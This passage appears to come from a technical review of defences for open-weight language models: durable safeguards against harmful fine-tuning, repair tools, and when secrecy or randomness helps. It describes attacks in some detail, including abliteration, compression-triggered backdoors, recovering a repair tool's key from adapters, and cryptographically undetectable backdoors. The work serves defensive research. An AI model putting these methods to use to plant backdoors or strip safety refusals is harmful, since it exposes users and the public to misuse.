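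Testers also find only the kinds of harm they test for. A standard set of harmful requests would not reveal a translation model that confuses friend and foe, or a backdoor that becomes active after compression but still needs its trigger phrase. Comparing the model's answers to the same prompts before and after the alteration could reveal some unexpected changes, as Dardini and colleagues suggest. After a repair, answers to harmful requests should differ, but answers to ordinary questions should mostly stay the same. This comparison would still miss a backdoor with a hidden trigger phrase, unless the test prompts happened to include that phrase.

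#### Noise as a cheap probe

Users planning a long fine-tuning run would prefer to find problems before paying for the run. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the weights, or quantizing them heavily, and then testing the altered model. They tried this on a one-billion-weight FAB model that had been prepared to insert advertisements. Advertisements appeared in 0.6% of answers with a little noise, 11.6% with twice as much and 99.1% with four times as much. Quantization to 8 bits did not reveal the behaviour (0.4%), but quantization to 4 bits did (91.8%).

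The probe must therefore be strong enough to reveal the harmful behaviour, but a user doesn't know in advance how strong that is. Too much noise would presumably damage an honest model as well, so the user would need to compare the result with that of a trusted model under the same noise.

A probe that tests one kind of alteration can also miss an attack triggered by another. Zhan and colleagues prepared one model to misbehave only after merging. It inserted the brand name in every answer after a merge and in none after quantization or pruning. Quantization errors closely resemble random noise, so a noise probe would probably have missed this attack. A publisher who expects the probe might also train the model to behave well under noise. None of these papers tests that, so their results are evidence only that the probe works against publishers who haven't prepared for it.

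Adding noise also does not reliably remove an attack. Hong and colleagues added noise to the image classifiers that was about as large as the rounding errors. This restored the accuracy of the network that failed under quantization at 8 bits, but not at 4 bits. The backdoor still worked about 98% of the time at 8 bits.

#### Calibration and retraining with refusals

Egashira and colleagues tried to make pruning itself safer by calibrating it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They tested two pruning methods on three models, deleting half of the weights each time. With SparseGPT, the attack success rate fell from between 36% and 89% to less than 4% on every model, and scores on general benchmarks fell by 3 to 4 points. With Wanda, the attack success rate stayed between 87% and 93%. SparseGPT probably did better because it adjusts the remaining weights to preserve the model's behaviour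 on the calibration texts, while Wanda uses the texts only to choose which weights to delete.

Retraining the pruned model also worked when half of the training data consisted of refusals. The attack success rate of the prepared Qwen2.5-7B fell almost to zero within five steps. Training on general instructions alone didn't help.

Both tests favoured the defender. The refusals came from the same dataset that Egashira and colleagues had used to build the attack, and the defender knew which behaviour to remove. Unlike developers of persistent backdoors, the publisher had not tried to make the behaviour survive retraining.

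#### A limit on how small a trigger can be

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate how far a network's weights must move before its answer to a given input can change. Let γ be the margin by which the score of the network's preferred answer exceeds that of the next best, and let L be an upper limit on how fast the scores can change as the weights move. An alteration Δθ can change the answer only if

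‖Δθ‖ ≥ γ / (√2 · L).

For instance, with a margin of 2 and L equal to 10, any alteration smaller than about 0.14 does not change the answer, so it cannot trigger hidden behaviour on that input, however the publisher prepared the weights.

This kind of guarantee suits light compression better than repair. It covers one input at a time and depends on a reliable value for L, which is hard to obtain for a large network. A repair must also change the model's answers to at least some harmful requests, so it has to exceed the threshold on those requests. The formula can still rule out unwanted changes on other inputs with larger margins, but it can't show that the repair turned the harmful answers into refusals.

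## Attacks on repaired models whose weights are public

Once a repairer publishes the repaired weights, an attacker can train them again, and the repairer can't fix the attacker's copy. Most tests of repair tools stop as soon as the tool has run. Research on durable safeguards gives better evidence about the effects of further training, because developers design these safeguards to withstand it. Most repair tools aren't designed for that, so it would be surprising if their effects lasted longer than those of durable safeguards, but this is an inference from research on the safeguards.

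### How durable safeguards work

*A Few Steps Further*, by Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, sorts fifteen durable safeguards by what their developers wanted to happen when an attacker fine-tunes the released model on harmful examples. Twelve are meant to make the training fail, so that the model keeps refusing. The other three are meant to let the model learn to comply but make it lose so much general ability that its answers are of little use.

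The developer nearly always adds something to ordinary safety training, which minimises a loss L_align. Zloczower and colleagues describe four templates for this addition.

Vaccine and VAA are both designed to keep the model safe under small disturbances. During safety training, Vaccine shifts the model's internal activity by a limited amount at every layer, in a direction chosen to do damage, and trains the model to respond safely anyway. VAA first runs a trial attack to find which safety examples the model forgets, then gives those examples more influence in training while also disturbing the weights. The released model should end up in the middle of a region where small changes do little harm.

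RepNoise takes a second approach, which is to remove the information that harmful training would use. It pushes the model's activations on harmful inputs towards random noise, which leaves little structure for an attacker's gradient updates to build on.

Other developers rehearse the attack. In outline, they minimise

L_align(θ) + λ · L_after(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h).

SimAttack rehearses an attack by briefly fine-tuning the current weights θ on harmful data D_h. L_after scores the resulting weights θ′, and λ sets how much the rehearsal counts. L_after is low when the attacked model still behaves safely, if the safeguard is meant to block harmful learning, or when the model has stopped working, if harmful learning is meant to backfire. Booster rehearses a single step and penalises any progress the attack makes in that step. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) rehearses many-step attacks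 and scores the model at points along the way. CTRAP rehearses one step and trains the attacked model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation.

The remaining template is designed to make a model lose ability as it learns harmful behaviour, and it uses no rehearsal. SEAM makes the gradients for harmful answers and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions, so each training step that improves harmful answers should make the model worse at ordinary tasks. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. Later harmful training has to reverse this, which the developers expect to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

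LoX is the closest of the fifteen to a post-hoc repair tool, because it edits a finished model without further training. Like Safe LoRA, it starts from the change that safety training made to each weight matrix. It then adds more of that change's strongest singular directions to the weights, much as NLSR exaggerates safety training to build its reference model. The edit should move the model to a flatter region, where later changes to the weights have less effect. Zloczower and colleagues did not include LoX in their experiments, so their results don't show whether this kind of hardening edit survives long training.

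All four templates protect the model only near the released weights or along a short path away from them. Suppose a developer has made a model safe at every point within a distance of 1 of the released weights, and each attack step moves the weights by 0.01 in the same direction. The protection then covers the first hundred steps. It may last longer, but the training doesn't ensure this.

### Training for longer

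The first version of *A Few Steps Further*, from May 2026, tested a more elaborate attack than the current one. Its starting point was that developers had assumed an attacker who minimises only L_h, the loss on harmful answers. Real attackers also want a working model, so the researchers had theirs minimise

L_h(θ) + λL_c(θ),

where L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks. An attacker who tracks L_c can steer away from the collapse that CTRAP or SDD should cause. The share of harmful responses rose by between 0.200 and 0.738 on a scale from 0 to 1, and average capability barely moved on almost every model.

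The results to rely on are in the current version, from October 2026, which drops this experiment. Zloczower and colleagues now use the plain harmful-only attack that developers use, and run it for three full passes through 9,000 harmful examples. They tested Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method on four open models, at three learning rates each, for 72 runs in total. At 21 points in every run, they had a judge model score the answers to 1,000 harmful requests from 0 to 1, and measured general capability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

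Every one of the 72 models was more harmful at the end than at release. Even a tiny increase would count, but the average rise was 0.372. On Llama-3.1, at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended almost as harmful as one with no defence. The main exception was VAA on Zephyr, another open chat model, where the harm score stayed low. Capability was also reduced, so some of the apparent safety may have come from the model being weaker. In some other runs, harmfulness returned only with a loss of capability.

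The two versions' figures are not comparable because the first counted harmful responses and the second averaged a graded score. The second version's finding is also simpler. An attacker does not need to know which safeguard a developer used, or understand it, to keep training.

#### Reading a cost curve

Measuring harmfulness repeatedly during an attack shows how it changes as the attacker trains the model further. A developer who tests at a single point learns only whether the model is still safe at that point. Repeated measurements can also show whether a safeguard postpones the damage or limits it, because harmfulness that is only postponed starts to rise later but reaches the same level, while harmfulness that is limited levels off lower.

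The curves in this paper probably overstate what a short attack costs. The researchers set the learning rate to rise and fall over the whole run, so an early point on the curve shows a long attack stopped partway. An attacker who planned to stop there would choose settings for a short run, and might do more damage for the same money.

Small differences between safeguards may also be unreliable. Each combination of safeguard, model and learning rate was run only once, and repeats can differ a great deal. In the May experiment, the average rise in harm for VAA on Qwen3-8B was 0.239 across three repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.285. The researchers also chose the settings for four of the safeguards using the same questions that measure capability in the results. Neither problem casts much doubt on the overall direction, which was the same in every run.

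### Searching over many attacks

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) cite earlier work showing that simple variations of a fine-tuning attack could still break safeguards for open-weight models. That work includes *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched systematically through the variations an attacker could try. It ran nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, including five that other researchers had already hardened. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings. It kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth.

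Without the limit on lost capability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one attack scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 59% before.

Even with the limit, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, on a harm scale from 0 to 1. Answers score higher on this scale if they are specific and convincing as well as compliant. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller searches on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, reached 0.88 and 0.93, so size alone offers no protection in this range.

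TAR did best among the five hardened models, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also made the model less useful. Before any attack, the model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% without TAR. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven safeguards themselves to each of three models, using the settings in the original papers. On the two chat models, the average across malicious attacks with Booster, SDD and two other safeguards was within 0.04 of the average with no safeguard. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

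Developers could reply that several of these safeguards were built for weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues also tested a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. They tuned Booster and a version of TAR against it, then searched again for the best attack. The tuned Booster cut the harm score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The tuned version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full attack, every tuned safeguard still ended with a harm score of 0.82 or higher. Durable safeguards can therefore work on some models against an attacker with a small budget.

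### Attacks that need no training

Developers of durable safeguards have concentrated on defending against fine-tuning, but anyone who has the weights can also edit them directly. Kuo and colleagues tested two well-known attacks, abliteration and prefilling, on models protected by TAR and SEAM. Abliteration finds the direction in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusal and edits the weights so that the model stops responding to it. Prefilling starts the model's answer with a few compliant words and lets the model continue.

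The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset. In the "best of 96" column, a request counts as answered if any of 96 differently edited copies of the model answered it. The column before it gives results for a single edit, which the researchers chose using a separate set of requests. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, before any attack.

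| Model | No attack | One edit | Best of 96 edits | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13% | not reported | 85% | 68.0% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% | 63.0% |
| With TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% | 47.4% |

Counting the best of 96 attempts makes the attack look more effective than it is, because the figure without an attack is not a best of 96. However, an attacker can easily make 96 copies, and against SEAM a single well-chosen edit was enough for most requests. The edited SEAM model still scored 61.5% on MMLU, so the attack left it almost as capable as before.

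The TAR model resisted much better here but again lost much of its general knowledge. Its results on other requests, from a benchmark called HarmBench, are less clear. The paper reports both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same best-of-96 attack, and the TAR model answered 29% of those requests with no attack. Prefilling alone had little effect on models of this size.

These results cast doubt on the premise of many durable safeguards, which are designed to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. A model trained on much of the internet already has the relevant knowledge, and safety training mostly stops it from answering, so an attacker can remove the refusals without teaching the model anything.

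Kuo and colleagues also tried a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning, which simulates abliteration during training. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. TAR alone lowered fine-tuning's success rate to 50.4%, while SEAM, RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster left it between 56.8% and 75.8%. With TAR and abliteration-resistant tuning together, fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. Combining them helped, but each defence worked mainly against the attack that its developers had simulated in training.

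### The case for longer rehearsals

If safeguards fail because the rehearsed attack is too short, developers could rehearse longer ones. The obstacle has been cost, since TAR runs a fresh simulated attack for every update of the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which spreads the cost over many updates. It runs one simulated attack of several hundred steps, records the total movement of the weights as an attack vector δ, and then trains the model for up to a thousand steps to minimise

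αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ),

where L is the loss on safe responses to harmful requests. The first term keeps the model safe after the recorded attack, and the second keeps it safe without one. PATCHER then runs a new simulated attack on the updated model and repeats the cycle. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for plain safety training and 2.5 for TAR.

The paper supports longer rehearsals with a bound on the relative error in the defender's training signal:

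error ≤ η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms.

T_test is the number of steps in the real attack, T_train is the number in the rehearsal, and η is the learning rate. The constants M₋, M₊ and G describe how sharply the losses change. A longer rehearsal shrinks the second term but doesn't stop the first from growing with the length of the real attack, which the attacker chooses after the defender has finished. The theory therefore favours longer rehearsals but doesn't guarantee that any rehearsal is long enough.

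In the experiments, 50 rehearsed steps gave little protection and 300 gave much more, with diminishing returns beyond that. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, after an attack in which a fifth of the data was harmful, the attack success rate on a standard set of requests was 18.2% with PATCHER and 56.0% with plain safety training. On Llama-3-8B, the rates were 56.4% with PATCHER and 90.7% with plain safety training. When the attacker's data came from a less similar source, the gap on the smaller model narrowed, with rates of 71.4% for PATCHER and 76.1% for plain safety training.

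#### How much depends on the judge

The size of the improvement depends heavily on which model judged the answers. Qwen3-Max, the judge for the main results, rated 51% of the smaller model's answers harmful after plain safety training and 21% after PATCHER, a gap of 30 percentage points averaged over three sets of requests. PATCHER also did better with each of the four other judges, but by only 3 to 6 points, because they rated far fewer answers harmful from the model with plain safety training.

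A student labelled a sample of the answers by hand to check Qwen3-Max, and agreed with 74% to 81% of its harmful ratings, depending on the set of requests. That agreement is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the difference was so much smaller with the other judges. PATCHER probably helps, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it helps a lot.

#### PATCHER against attackers who vary their methods

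PATCHER's developers also tested attackers who know about the defence and change the training settings, the objective, the order of the data or the type of fine-tuning. The overall attack success rate on the smaller model ranged from 4.0% to 44.9%, depending on the optimiser. Training with direct preference optimisation raised the rate above 40%, and a LoRA attack at a higher learning rate raised it above 60%. The developers acknowledge these weaknesses and suggest adding more kinds of attack to the rehearsal.

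This test is fairer than most in the field, and it found weaknesses. But the attackers mostly chose from standard alternatives. None designed an objective around the recorded attack vectors, for example by rewarding movement away from the directions PATCHER had rehearsed.

### Spreading refusal across more of the model

Two other defences aim to protect refusal from pruning attacks, which try to find and delete the neurons that matter most for it. Both defences start from a finished, safe model, so a repairer could in principle apply one after restoring refusals and before publishing the weights.

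*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) introduces ABS-Align, a method that locates the neurons a pruning attack called TwinBreak would remove. It switches these neurons off a few at a time while training the model to refuse without them, and at the end switches them all back on. The model should then have both its old refusal mechanism and a new one elsewhere.

Before ABS-Align, TwinBreak reached harm scores of 0.71 to 0.81 on four models, on a scale from 0 to 1. After ABS-Align, a fresh run of TwinBreak reached 0.11 to 0.33. A control experiment on Gemma-2-2B suggests that the choice of neurons matters. The harm score was 0.23 with the full method, 0.50 when random neurons were switched off instead, and 0.52 with the same training but no neurons switched off.

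In their adaptive test, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko let the attacker prune for 15 rounds instead of 5 and choose new neurons on the defended model, but the attacker had to use the same method of finding and deleting them. The scores rose to between 0.25 and 0.39, still well below those of the undefended models. Two other attacks in the paper, a second pruning method and abliteration, also did much worse than before. The threat model excludes fine-tuning.

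*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea. It switches off the safety neurons only while the model processes harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse in that state. On harmless requests, it leaves the neurons on and trains the model to match the original's answers. The attacker knows the defended model's weights and selects neurons afresh, so a defence that protected only the originally chosen neurons would fail. Across ten models, the attack succeeded on 80 to 279 of 313 requests before the defence and on 1 to 44 after it.

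Ying and colleagues assume an attacker who can delete a limited number of neurons but can't retrain the model or change its weights in any other way. They argue that heavier pruning would not help the attacker, and in one test, deleting a tenth of the candidate units left a small Qwen model unable to produce a valid answer. That supports their argument about pruning, but it doesn't cover attackers who fine-tune the model, because they don't have to delete anything.

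| Defence | What the attacker could change | What the test left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATCHER | Data, training settings, objective, full or LoRA fine-tuning | An attack designed around the rehearsed vectors | Attack success rate from 4% to above 60%, depending on the variation |
| ABS-Align | Number of pruning rounds, choice of neurons | Fine-tuning, a pruning rule designed for the defence | Harm score of 0.25–0.39, compared with 0.71–0.81 undefended |
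| Mask2Shield | Choice of neurons | Fine-tuning and all other weight changes | 1–44 successes out of 313, compared with 80–279 undefended |

The two pruning defences have the best results in the table, but they were tested against the most restricted attackers. Someone who downloads public weights has no reason to follow those restrictions, especially when fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples is enough to remove refusal from an ordinary model. The defences would be more convincing if their developers had also reported a short fine-tuning attack, even one they expected to succeed.

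ABS-Align makes models more resistant to manipulative prompts, regardless of who holds the weights. It lowered the average success rate of ten kinds of manipulative prompt from 42–69% to 13–33%, although its training data contained no such prompts. This would help a company that keeps its model on a private server, where fine-tuning attacks are impossible but users can still enter any prompt.

### Whether delay and cost are worth having

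A safeguard that eventually fails might still be useful if it makes the attack slow or expensive, as locks and passwords do. But public weights weaken this argument in several ways.

Someone who strips the safeguards from a model can upload the result for everyone else to use for free. Suppose a safeguard raises the cost of an attack from $10 to $1,000, and a thousand people want the stripped model. If each had to carry out the attack alone, the safeguard would add $990,000 to their combined cost. If one of them shares the result, it adds only $990, or about a dollar per person. The safeguard still stops people who can't find the shared copy, and it gives model hubs some time to look for such copies, but the original developer cannot recall the weights.

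The attacker can also choose the cheapest method. For a given model, the cost that matters is roughly

min(cost of fine-tuning, cost of a direct edit, cost of switching to another model).

Making fine-tuning a hundred times more expensive does nothing to prevent misuse if attackers can still use abliteration or switch to an unprotected model of similar ability. A safeguard is therefore most useful on a model that is clearly better than the unprotected alternatives, but attackers would also put the most effort into breaking that model.

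The size of the delay is also uncertain. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while other researchers' tests find that the best safeguards resist several hundred. Attacks also cost very little to begin with. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 cost less than $0.20, so a safeguard that made it a hundred times more expensive would still have left the cost under $20.

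These gains are modest, and the repairs also make models less useful to legitimate users, whether or not anyone attacks. Two independent studies found the large drop in general knowledge with TAR. PATCHER has a less obvious drawback. After LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics problems, it scored 16.6% or 20.0%, depending on adapter size, compared with 29.6% after full fine-tuning. Its developers suggest that a model trained to ignore small changes in its weights may also learn less from a legitimate user's adapter. Most people who adapt open models use such adapters, so this would be a serious problem.

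A lasting loss of capability after the attack would protect better than a delay, because the loss would remain in any copy of the stripped model that the attacker shared. In some of the runs in *A Few Steps Further*, the model became harmful again but much less competent. But those attackers did not try to preserve capability, and the paper's May version suggests that attackers who try can often do so. A developer who wants to claim this kind of protection needs to test against attackers who try to preserve capability.

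Delay is more valuable where somebody can limit the attacker's training. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service decides how many steps a customer may run and can check the model afterwards. If a plot of harmfulness against training steps stays low for the first few hundred steps, the company can set its limit there. Booster's result on Qwen3-8B against the weakened attack would be good in this setting. Delay is also more valuable against accidents, since a user who fine-tunes a public model on harmless data stops when the model has learned the task, rather than continuing until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

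For a repairer who wants to publish a model's weights, the useful figure is how much money or computing time the least demanding known attack takes, compared with the same attack on the model without the safeguard. Few papers report both. Zloczower and colleagues come close by plotting defended and undefended models together, but they measure training data rather than money or computing time. They also test only fine-tuning, while a full comparison would include abliteration, which needs no training.

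## Whether secrecy, randomness or proof can protect a public repair

The publisher who defeated NeWTral needed a copy of it. NeWTral's developers could have kept the tool private or added random choices that a publisher can't predict. They could also have looked for a repair proven to work regardless of what the publisher knows.

### What publication gives to each side

People in security have long disagreed about disclosure. Open-source developers publish their designs so that others can find the faults, while armies keep theirs secret. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a 2004 article in which the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when each side is right. His model sorts cases into four groups by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The last column of the table applies the model to repair tools, which Swire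 did not discuss.

| Swire's name for the case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example from model repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | Results showing how much ordinary fine-tuning a tool can withstand |
| Military | High | Low | The random seed for the next repair |
| Information sharing | High | High | The tool's code and trained weights |
| Public domain | Low | Low | Standard sets of harmful requests that everyone already has |

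Whether to publish the code and trained weights is a harder question. Publishing them lets defenders run the tool and other researchers find its faults, as two groups did when they measured how much general knowledge models lose under the durable safeguard TAR, but it also lets attackers practise on the tool.

Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many users, when information can't be shared with only the friendly ones, and when no central authority can install the defence for them. These conditions apply to people who download adapters from a public hub. A company that repairs models on its own server is closer to the military case, since it knows who its staff are and can install new versions itself. It could reasonably use a private variant of a tool whose general design is public.

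Secrecy also works better against a first attack than against repeated ones, because each attempt teaches the attacker something. In *Security & Obscurity*, a mailing-list exchange with Swire, Aitel (2004) objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't so when the program runs on somebody else's system. Aitel's objection therefore applies to a repair tool that anyone can download, but not to one that runs on a company's server. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) also considered communication among attackers. With repair tools, one publisher who works out how to beat a tool can tell the others.

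The model doesn't show how much secrecy helps in a given case because, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* points out, it ranks its factors only as high or low. Testers of repair tools could measure this more precisely by counting how many trial repairs a publisher must run before an attack works.

#### The comparison with software patches

A software patch is also a public repair, and attackers study patches. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), compared programs before and after patching. Many patches add a missing check on the program's input, and an input that fails the new check will probably trigger the flaw in the old version. They automatically produced such inputs from the patches for five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. It took about 24 hours for 80% of computers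 even to check for a new patch, so an attacker who received it early could attack computers that didn't have it yet.

Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called Brumley and colleagues' claim overstated, because an input that triggers a flaw is far from a working attack and their method automates only one of the steps. The criticism is fair, since they count any input that breaks a safety rule as an exploit, and their method covers only flaws that can be fixed by adding a check. But real attacks support the general concern, since the empirical study *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure of a flaw than after limited disclosure.

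Publishing a model repair tool carries a different risk from publishing a software patch. A correct patch protects everyone who installs it, even from attackers who have studied it, so the danger lasts only until people update. But a model publisher who has studied a repair tool can defeat it, leaving even people who run it promptly unprotected.

Developers of repair tools have one advantage over attackers, which is that they can release a new version after someone has downloaded an adapter, when its publisher can no longer change that copy. A user can then apply version 2 to an adapter that was prepared to defeat version 1. This helps only if the attack fails against version 2, and the attack will probably still work if both versions rely on the same assumption. The attacks on NeWTral and on truncation were each tested against the version the attacker had prepared for, so those tests don't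 show how long a revised version would keep working.

### Methods, keys, seeds and tests

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender may rely on a secret only if it is easy to replace and hard to infer. Swire similarly exempts private keys, passwords and safe combinations from disclosure. A repair method is not easy to replace, because developing a new one takes months. That leaves a key, a random seed and the set of test prompts as candidates for secrecy.

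An attacker can recover a fixed key by comparing the adapters they submit with the ones the tool returns. Suppose the tool multiplies each weight change by a secret d × d matrix C, so that an adapter BA comes back as CBA. The attacker knows A and B, so they can work out CB, which shows what C does to the directions in B. An adapter of rank r reveals C's effect on r directions, so d/r well-chosen adapters reveal the whole key. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, that is 256 adapters, and the same 256 reveal the keys for every layer. If the service accepts full-rank weight changes, one upload is enough.

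The tool could draw a new key for every repair, which makes the key a random seed and leaves no lasting secret to leak. But the publisher still knows how the tool draws keys and can prepare for that.

Secrecy is easier to defend for a private test set, because new prompts take little work to write. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list held-out private evaluations among the defences against attackers who can tamper with training data. A publisher who doesn't know the prompts can't train an adapter to behave well on only those prompts.

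If a repaired model answers a share p of all harmful requests, the chance that n randomly chosen test prompts all miss the problem is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With 50 prompts, the test almost never misses a model that answers half of all harmful requests. It misses about 8% of models that answer 5% of them, and about 60% of models that answer 1%. A backdoored model answers almost no harmful requests without the trigger, so keeping the prompts private does nothing against a backdoor. A hub that reports a pass or fail for every upload also gradually reveals its test, so it would have to limit attempts or keep changing the prompts.

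### Optimising against a random repair

Write R(θ, s) for the result of repairing weights θ with seed s. The publisher can't know which seed the repairer will draw but can draw N seeds privately, repair the adapter with each, and maximise the average harm

(1/N) Σ H(R(θ, sᵢ)),

again subject to the repaired model being useful. The error in this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the publisher needs a reasonable sample of seeds and never the actual one.

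Suppose harm is a + b, the publisher has three units to divide between a and b, and the repair deletes one of the two. If the repair always deletes a, the publisher puts all three units into b and the harm remains 3. If it deletes a or b with equal probability, the average harm is 1.5 however the units are divided. Randomness halves the average harm, and the publisher needs six units instead of three to bring it back to 3.

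The division still matters if the model complies only when a certain amount of harm remains. If 1.5 units are enough, splitting the units evenly works against every seed. If it takes 3, the publisher has to put all the units in one place and succeeds half the time. Lee and colleagues' spread-out attack suggests that the lower threshold is realistic. They spread the harm across 16 directions, and the model stayed fully compliant after the repair deleted the two strongest. Deleting two at random would presumably have worked no better.

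A tool that deletes k of n parts at random removes, on average, a fraction k/n of any harm stored in them. To remove an average of 90% of the harm, it must delete 90% of the parts, which also removes an average of 90% of any legitimate skill stored in the same n parts.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) reached a similar theoretical conclusion about adding noise to a classifier's inputs to disrupt backdoors. The noise works if the defender knows how far a triggered input can differ from an ordinary one. But an attacker who knows the size or type of noise in advance can build a trigger that survives it. In the extreme case, only noise strong enough to ruin the classifier would remove the backdoor.

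Randomness still increases the computing an attacker needs in some settings, because averaging over N seeds takes N repairs at every step of the attack. If a randomised tool were as slow as NeWTral, which took 565 seconds for one adapter, averaging over 100 seeds would take almost 16 hours of computing per step. Randomness helps most when different seeds produce very different repairs that all keep the legitimate skill, because then no single adapter can withstand most of them.

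The protection randomness gives also depends on how many people run the tool. Suppose an adapter defeats the repair on 10% of seeds. A company that repairs it once has a 90% chance of avoiding a harmful model, but if 10,000 people download it and each repairs their own copy, about 1,000 end up with a harmful model.

A repairer can improve these odds by repairing the same adapter with several seeds, testing each result and keeping the safest. An attack that defeats half of all seeds will defeat all five independently drawn seeds only about 3% of the time. This works only if the test can reveal the harm, so it doesn't help against backdoors with an unknown trigger. The seeds must also be fresh. NLSR chooses layers at random, but an attacker could predict the choice if the repairer used a default seed from public code.

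### Returning to a trusted base

A repair R that discards the whole weight change Δθ defeats every attack, because it always returns the original model θ₀, so R(θ₀ + Δθ) = θ₀ for every Δθ. The worst possible harm is then H(θ₀), the harm of a model the repairer already trusts, but the repaired model keeps none of the new skill.

Partial repairs give up some of this certainty to keep some of the skill. Let S be the set of all models that a tool can output. An informed publisher can obtain any model in S by releasing an adapter that the tool turns into it, so the worst case is

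max H(m), for m in S with U(m) ≥ u.

Protection in the worst case doesn't depend on how well the tool treats ordinary adapters. Halving every weight change, for instance, gives no such protection, because the publisher can release a change twice as large. An exact projection does limit S to the models within the preserved directions, but a publisher can start from one of those models, which the projection leaves unchanged. The published tools have similar gaps. Safe LoRA keeps any layer whose change is similar enough to its projection, and DG-Hard keeps every pattern above its cut-off.

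Restricting which models a tool can output never makes its worst case more harmful, but it can reduce the most skill the tool can preserve. The strictest tool always returns θ₀, and the loosest leaves the model unchanged. Harm and skill need not fall at the same rate as restrictions tighten, so a tool in between can still reduce harm enough to justify the lost skill. But proving that such a tool is safe means showing that every useful model it can output is harmless. Lu and colleagues found harmful weight changes in randomly chosen directions and at small sizes, so such a proof looks unlikely for tools that limit the direction or size of weight changes.

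#### A certificate for individual answers

Mathematicians can prove more modest things. Evans and Tanner, whose general limit on small weight changes appeared earlier, also give an exact result for truncating a network's last layer. Let z be the internal signal that reaches the layer for a given input, and let δ pick out the difference in score between the best answer and the runner-up. Deleting all but the k strongest directions reduces that difference by

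s = Σ σᵢ (δᵀuᵢ)(vᵢᵀz), summed over the deleted directions,

and the runner-up overtakes when s exceeds the original margin. Suppose the tool deletes two directions with strengths 3 and 1, and the products of the two brackets are 0.5 and −0.2. Then s is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and a margin of 2 survives.

A repairer could use this to confirm that truncation didn't change particular answers. Such a check is useful because Evans and Tanner also found in experiments that low-rank compression could reliably activate hidden backdoors in networks whose accuracy looked normal beforehand. However, the check covers only one layer and, like the general limit, can't show that refusals have returned.

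### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that no inspection can be reliable in general, so a repairer cannot count on avoiding the trade-off by inspecting each adapter and discarding only the malicious ones. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few minor digits of the application.

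The first of two constructions for planting a backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a signature check to the classifier, which then gives whatever answer the company wants on any input that carries a valid signature. This works with any classifier. Unless someone breaks the signature scheme, a user who can only submit inputs won't find one on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Even a user who has seen some inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make new ones. The backdoor also survives further training by gradient descent. But someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check.

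The second construction withstands full inspection but applies only to particular training methods. One is random Fourier features, in which the trainer draws a layer of random numbers and fits a simple classifier on top. The company uses the prescribed method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Distinguishing the result from an honestly trained classifier would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. A similar construction works for certain networks with one hidden layer.

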